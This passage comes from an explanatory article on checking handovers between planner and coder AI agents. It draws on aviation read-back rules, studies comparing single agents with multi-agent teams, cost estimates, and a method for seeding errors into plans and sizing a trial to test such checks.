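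A fresh context adds little enough overhead to use by default. Song found that Claude's reviews had a combined score of 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the original conversation, which was not a significant difference. A second review in the original conversation scored 21.7%, significantly worse than a fresh one. A fresh session keeps the coder's arguments out of the checker's context, but the checker will still have any tendency that comes from training.

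**Using another model family** for the checker is the only automated option here that changes the model's own tendencies. The evidence favours it for general reasoning and for combining programs, but less clearly for reviewing code. The replacement also needs to be capable. In Song's experiment, the cheapest outside reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, found 20% of the errors per session when given the request, fewer than the 27% Claude found in its own work. A developer who can't afford a second strong model for every task could reserve it for plans with many conditions or edge cases.

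A person can make the same mistakes as a model, just as Knight and Leveson's programmers made some of the same mistakes as each other. The best person to ask is the user, who knows what the requirement was supposed to mean.

**A role prompt** comes last. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, varying the prompt style raised the benefit of voting only from 41% to 44% of what independence would have allowed. They compared plain instructions, step-by-step reasoning and requests for unconventional solutions, so they didn't directly test a role such as "strict reviewer". Such a role might make a checker more thorough, but a model that misreads "duplicates" when coding will probably also misread it when reviewing.

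## Deciding when the loop is worth its cost, and testing it

Every read-back and every check takes time and tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for), so a developer has to decide which parts of a plan justify them. Pilots don't have to repeat everything either. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, defines read-back as repeating a message "or an appropriate part thereof" (quoted in *Read-back or Hear-back*).

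### What pilots have to repeat

ICAO's standards require flight crews to read back the safety-related parts of a clearance, and controllers to listen and correct any discrepancy. ICAO's *Importance of ATC Readback and Hearback* (2025) explains that drivers on the airfield must read back too. National rules list the items that must be read back. The British version of the European list, which the UK's Civil Aviation Authority publishes in *SERA.8015 Air traffic control clearances*, is longer than the American list.

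| Instruction | UK and European rule | US guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Stop short of a runway | Always read back | Must read back |
| Enter a runway | Always read back | Always read back when taxiing |
| Altitude or heading | Always read back | Should read back |
| Runway to use | Always read back | Should read back |
| Speed, altimeter setting, radio channel, transponder code | Always read back | Acknowledge |
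| Most taxi instructions | Read back, or acknowledge clearly | Acknowledge, apart from the runway items above |

The FAA's *VFR Pattern ATC Readbacks*, a training handout, summarizes the American approach as "Read back the critical numbers. Acknowledge the rest. Clarify anything unclear." The strictest rule covers instructions to hold short of a runway, because a misunderstanding can put two aircraft on the same runway. If a pilot doesn't read back that instruction, the controller must ask for it, according to the FAA (2023).

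Short lists make sense on a crowded radio because there is little time to repeat things that don't matter. At the five busy approach facilities that Prinzo and colleagues recorded in 2003 and 2004, each aircraft used about 76 seconds of airtime. A new aircraft arrived every 86 seconds in the approach sectors and every 66 seconds in the departure sectors.

Radio frequencies for traffic between airports are less crowded. Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, found the frequency in use 35% of the time on average, but 64% in the busiest hour. The busy periods came with dense traffic, bad weather and turbulence, when pilots most need to make requests. A busy frequency also discourages read-backs. A developer can create the same weakness by letting agents skip read-backs when time or budget is tight.

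### What a coder should repeat

Agents don't compete for a radio channel, and a program can compare exact text with almost no computation, so a coder's list can be longer than a pilot's. The suggested list below follows aviation's principle of matching the effort to the harm a misunderstanding could do.

| Part of the plan | Closest item in aviation | What the coder returns |
|---|---|---|
| An irreversible action, such as deleting records or sending messages | Entering a runway | The action, its exact target and any condition on it |
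| An interface, such as a function name, parameter order, data format or unit | An altitude or heading | The exact text, for a program to compare |
| A boundary case, such as zero or an empty list | An altitude restriction | The output for an input the planner chose |
| A term with two readings | None, since standard phrases are meant to prevent them | The output for an input on which the readings differ |
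| A convention the existing code already follows | An altitude printed on a chart | Nothing, unless the plan changes it |
| An ordinary step that is easy to undo and has a test | A routine taxi instruction | An acknowledgement with the plan's version number |

The row on conventions comes from the FAA's *ATC Clearances and Aircraft Separation* (2015), which tells pilots not to read back altitudes from a published procedure unless the controller states them. Both sides already have the chart. A coder that can see the project's style guide likewise doesn't need to read it back.

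Software can find many of the items in the first three rows by searching the plan for commands that delete or send things, function signatures and numerical limits. Terms with two readings are harder to find, because a planner that could spot the ambiguity would usually have removed it, so asking for at least one worked example on every plan is safer.

Conditions on irreversible actions deserve extra care. The CAA requires UK controllers giving a conditional clearance to state the condition before the instruction and repeat it briefly afterwards. A planner could likewise write, "If the account has been closed for two years, delete its records. Only accounts closed for two years." The repetition adds a few tokens and makes the condition harder to overlook.

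### What the loop costs

Lyu and colleagues timed their repair, which combined question rewording and the monitor agent, in seconds per attempt. They used short problems and GPT-3.5.

| Team | Original | Full repair | Repair without the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Collaboration | 10.9 | 13.6 | 11.3 |
| MetaGPT | 14.8 | 18.4 | 15.3 |
| PairCoder | 16.4 | 20.1 | 17.3 |

The full repair added 2.7 to 3.7 seconds to each team's running time, an increase of about a quarter. Lyu and colleagues attribute all of that to the monitor's two extra model calls, but removing the monitor saved only 2.3 to 3.1 seconds. They call the delay modest because a full run typically takes more than 30 seconds, although the measured attempts were all much shorter. They don't give token counts, so the cost in money is unknown.

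A read-back also needs at least two extra calls, one for the coder's reply and one for the planner's check, so its delay might be similar, or shorter if the coder returns only a few example outputs. Corrections would add more calls.

Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, had GPT-5.6 models rebuild 200 programs from their documentation and a working copy whose code they couldn't see. A lead agent passed subtasks to workers, usually four or five of them. Teams scored higher than a single agent but cost three to seven times as much. They took about 3.5 times as long as a single agent when the lead waited for its workers. Letting the lead keep working cut that to 1.4 times but lowered the score by about six points, because the lead often acted on partial results or finished before its workers had. Detailed instructions to collect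 every report before proceeding closed the gap in score but raised the time to 3.1 times a single agent's. A planner-coder team that lets the coder start before the planner has confirmed the read-back similarly risks worse results to save time.

When Samway and colleagues let agents message one another during the work, the two stronger models scored about the same as before, and the weakest lost 4.4 to 7.1 points. Most of the messages were status reports to a lead that would receive the workers' results anyway. These results are only weak evidence against read-backs, which have a narrower purpose, but they are a reason not to add open-ended discussion in the hope of catching misunderstandings.

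A rough calculation can show whether the loop is worth its cost. Suppose the coder misreads 5% of its plans and the loop stops 38% of those misreadings, as in the earlier leakage example. The loop then prevents 1.9 wrong programs per 100 tasks. If it costs 5 cents a task, each prevented failure costs about $2.60. If false alarms also spoil one good program per 100 tasks, the net benefit falls to 0.9 programs and the cost of each rises to about $5.60. That is cheap if a wrong program would corrupt customer records, but expensive if the user would notice the mistake at once and run the request again.

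### Letting one agent plan and code

A developer can also remove the handover by giving one agent the whole task, so that everything stays in one context.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, support this with a result from information theory called the data processing inequality. If *X* is the requirement, *P* the plan and *C* a program written from the plan alone, then

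*I*(*X*; *C*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *P*),

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. The program can't reflect more of the requirement than the plan preserved. Sending the coder the original requirement as well removes this limit.

The argument assumes that a single agent makes perfect use of everything in its context. Tran and Kiela expect teams to become competitive when the single agent doesn't do this, or when the team uses more computing power. In their tests on questions that require combining several facts, single agents matched or beat teams given the same number of reasoning tokens.

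*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) reports a similar result from about 7,950 simulated customer-service conversations. The study compared one agent with a team of three, using the same model and token budget for both, to test a rule that teams help when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time. In the two settings where the rule predicted a benefit, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower than the single agent. Without the budget limit, the team at best matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

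Dividing up a code review among agents doesn't seem to help much either. *When Single Agent Is Enough* compared a system of 18 specialised reviewers with one agent given all their instructions in a single prompt, and also tested a second pair of designs. The single agents did about as well or better at writing review comments and revising code. The study used GPT-4o-mini, an old model, and relied heavily on language models as judges.

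Some evidence does favor teams. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) compared them with a single agent that answered each question many times and took a majority vote. With similar amounts of computation, agents that debated scored 1.3 percentage points higher, and models that combined one another's answers scored 2.7 points higher. These are small gains on a general-knowledge test. A single agent that revised its own answers did worse than one that answered once.

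*WybeCoder* (2026) makes a stronger case for splitting up work on code that needs a proof. Its team of agents divides the proof into smaller goals. A single run of the team kept benefiting from more computing power until about 1,200 model calls, whereas with agents working in sequence, it was better to start a second run after about 22 calls. A formal goal is hard to misread, and a proof tool can check each piece, so handing over formal goals avoids most of the problems that a prose plan causes.

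Much seems to depend on whether the work can be divided. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), the effect of using a team ranged from an 80.8% improvement on financial reasoning that splits into parts to a 70.0% loss on planning tasks whose steps depend on one another. Teams also helped less when a single agent already did well. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which studied teams running on one model, attributes their losses to coordination overhead, not just long contexts.

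Planning and then coding a small function is sequential work, so one agent looks like the better default when the requirement, plan and code fit comfortably in its context. That agent can still misread the user, so a separate checker with a fresh context may be useful. Two agents make more sense when the project is too big for one context or divides into parts with testable interfaces.

Samway and colleagues' results suggest that the direction of the handover matters too. A strong lead that used cheap workers to investigate and plan, then wrote the code itself, got 47.5% of the benefit of an all-strong team for 13.9% of the extra cost. When cheap workers wrote the code, the team scored lower than a single strong agent and cost more. Developers who pair an expensive planner with a cheap coder to save money may do better to reverse the roles, at least on tasks where most of the difficulty is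 finding out what the program should do. On a much smaller set of 16 tasks, where the project's outline already set the plan, delegating the coding helped most.

Samway and colleagues didn't give the single agent the same budget as the teams, so some of the teams' advantage may come from the extra computing power. A developer can find out whether it does for a particular product by running a trial.

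### Planting errors in the plans

Misreadings may be rare in everyday work, so seeding errors is a faster way to test the loop than waiting for misreadings to occur. The developer starts with plans that are known to work and damages one line in each, using the five patterns that Lyu and colleagues found.

| Pattern | Sound line | Seeded line |
|---|---|---|
| Core concept | Delete every value that occurs more than once, including its first copy | Remove all duplicates |
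| Condition | Give zero a sign of 0 | (Line deleted) |
| Edge case | If the list is empty, return None | Handle an empty list appropriately |
| Complex logic | Group the points by row. Within each row, sort them by column | Sort the coordinates of each row by columns |
| Relational phrase | Keep *x* if *x* ≥ 2*y* | Keep *x* if it is at least twice more than *y* |

A hundred seeded plans, twenty for each pattern, would be a reasonable start. Each needs a hidden test that fails if the code follows the wrong reading. The damaged plan should replace the sound one in the planner's context, as if the planner had written it. Otherwise the planner can check the read-back against a sound plan, which it wouldn't have in real use. The user's requirement should stay in the planner's context if it would normally be there.

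The instructions for Lyu and colleagues' monitor follow these same five patterns, so a trial that seeds only errors of these kinds would overstate how well it catches errors in general. Adding a few errors of other kinds, such as a wrong unit or an outdated version of the plan, would show whether a checker finds problems its prompt doesn't mention.

The developer then runs the same tasks under six conditions:

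1. **No loop.** The coder works straight from the plan.
2. **Read-back.** The coder restates the listed items, and the planner confirms or corrects them.
3. **Cross-checker.** A separate agent compares the code with the requirement.
4. **Both checks.**
5. **An untreated re-run.** The team without a loop tries every task again, because some failures disappear on a second attempt with no help.
6. **One agent with equal compute.** It receives the requirement and as many tokens as the team with both checks used.

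The single agent can't take part in the seeded trial, because it never receives the damaged plan and would have an unfair advantage. It belongs in a separate trial that runs all six conditions on ordinary tasks with undamaged plans. That trial also reveals false alarms, which can't be counted if every plan contains an error.

To compare conditions at equal compute, it is better to add up the tokens each one actually used than to rely on providers' controls for limiting a model's reasoning. Tran and Kiela found that these controls can be unreliable, particularly with Gemini 2.5, and can make teams look better than they are. If the single agent stops long before it reaches its budget, it can use the remaining tokens for further attempts and choose among them with the tests it is allowed to see.

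| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Read-back completeness | The share of listed items that appear in the coder's reply |
| Errors caught | The share of seeded errors that someone corrects before the code is final |
| False alarms | The share of sound plans or programs that draw an objection, and how many of them the objection spoils |
| Final correctness | The share of programs that pass the hidden tests |
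| Cost | Tokens read, tokens written, money and time per task |

The developer should choose final correctness as the deciding measure before looking at the data, because with five measures and six conditions, some comparison will probably look impressive by chance. The other measures help explain the result. For example, if completeness is high but few errors are caught, the planner is probably approving bad read-backs. The developer could test that directly by giving the planner a mix of correct read-backs and ones with planted errors.

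### How many tasks the trial needs

Suppose the team without a loop fails 10% of ordinary tasks, and the developer wants to know whether a read-back cuts that to 5%. A common standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, with a 5% risk of a false positive when there is no difference. The number of tasks for each condition is then approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

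where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% chance. With 0.10 and 0.05, this is 7.84 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025, or about 430 tasks.

| Failure rate without the loop | Failure rate with it | Tasks per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | about 80 |
| 20% | 10% | about 200 |
| 10% | 5% | about 430 |
| 10% | 8% | about 3,200 |

The first row shows why seeding is useful. If damaged plans fail 40% of the time, a hundred of them are enough to find out whether a check halves the failures, but not to compare the five patterns, since twenty plans per pattern gives only a rough idea.

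Repeated runs of a task show how much luck affects its result, but they don't count as separate tasks. Running 43 tasks ten times each still covers only 43 kinds of difficulty. A good approach is to average the runs of each task and calculate margins of error from the differences between tasks, as Samway and colleagues did with three runs per task.

They also compared the team and the single agent on the same tasks, which can reduce the number of tasks needed. A team might fail 43 of 430 tasks without a loop and 21 with a read-back. If the read-back fixed 26 failures and broke 4 working programs, the evidence that it helps is strong. If it fixed 40 and broke 18, the net gain is still 22 tasks, but much more of it could be luck. When a loop fixes 6% of tasks and breaks 1%, running about 220 tasks with and without it is enough.

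Comparing the read-back, the cross-checker, the combination and the single agent with the basic team creates four chances of a false positive. Dividing the 5% risk among the four comparisons further raises the number of tasks needed, from about 430 to about 610, before any reduction from running every condition on the same tasks.

The full trial runs 430 ordinary tasks under six conditions and 100 seeded plans under five. That makes 3,080 runs, which cost about $1,500 at 50 cents each. A team with less to spend could begin with the seeded plans and drop any check that misses most of the errors. The seeded plans are worth keeping afterwards because a new model may misread different lines.
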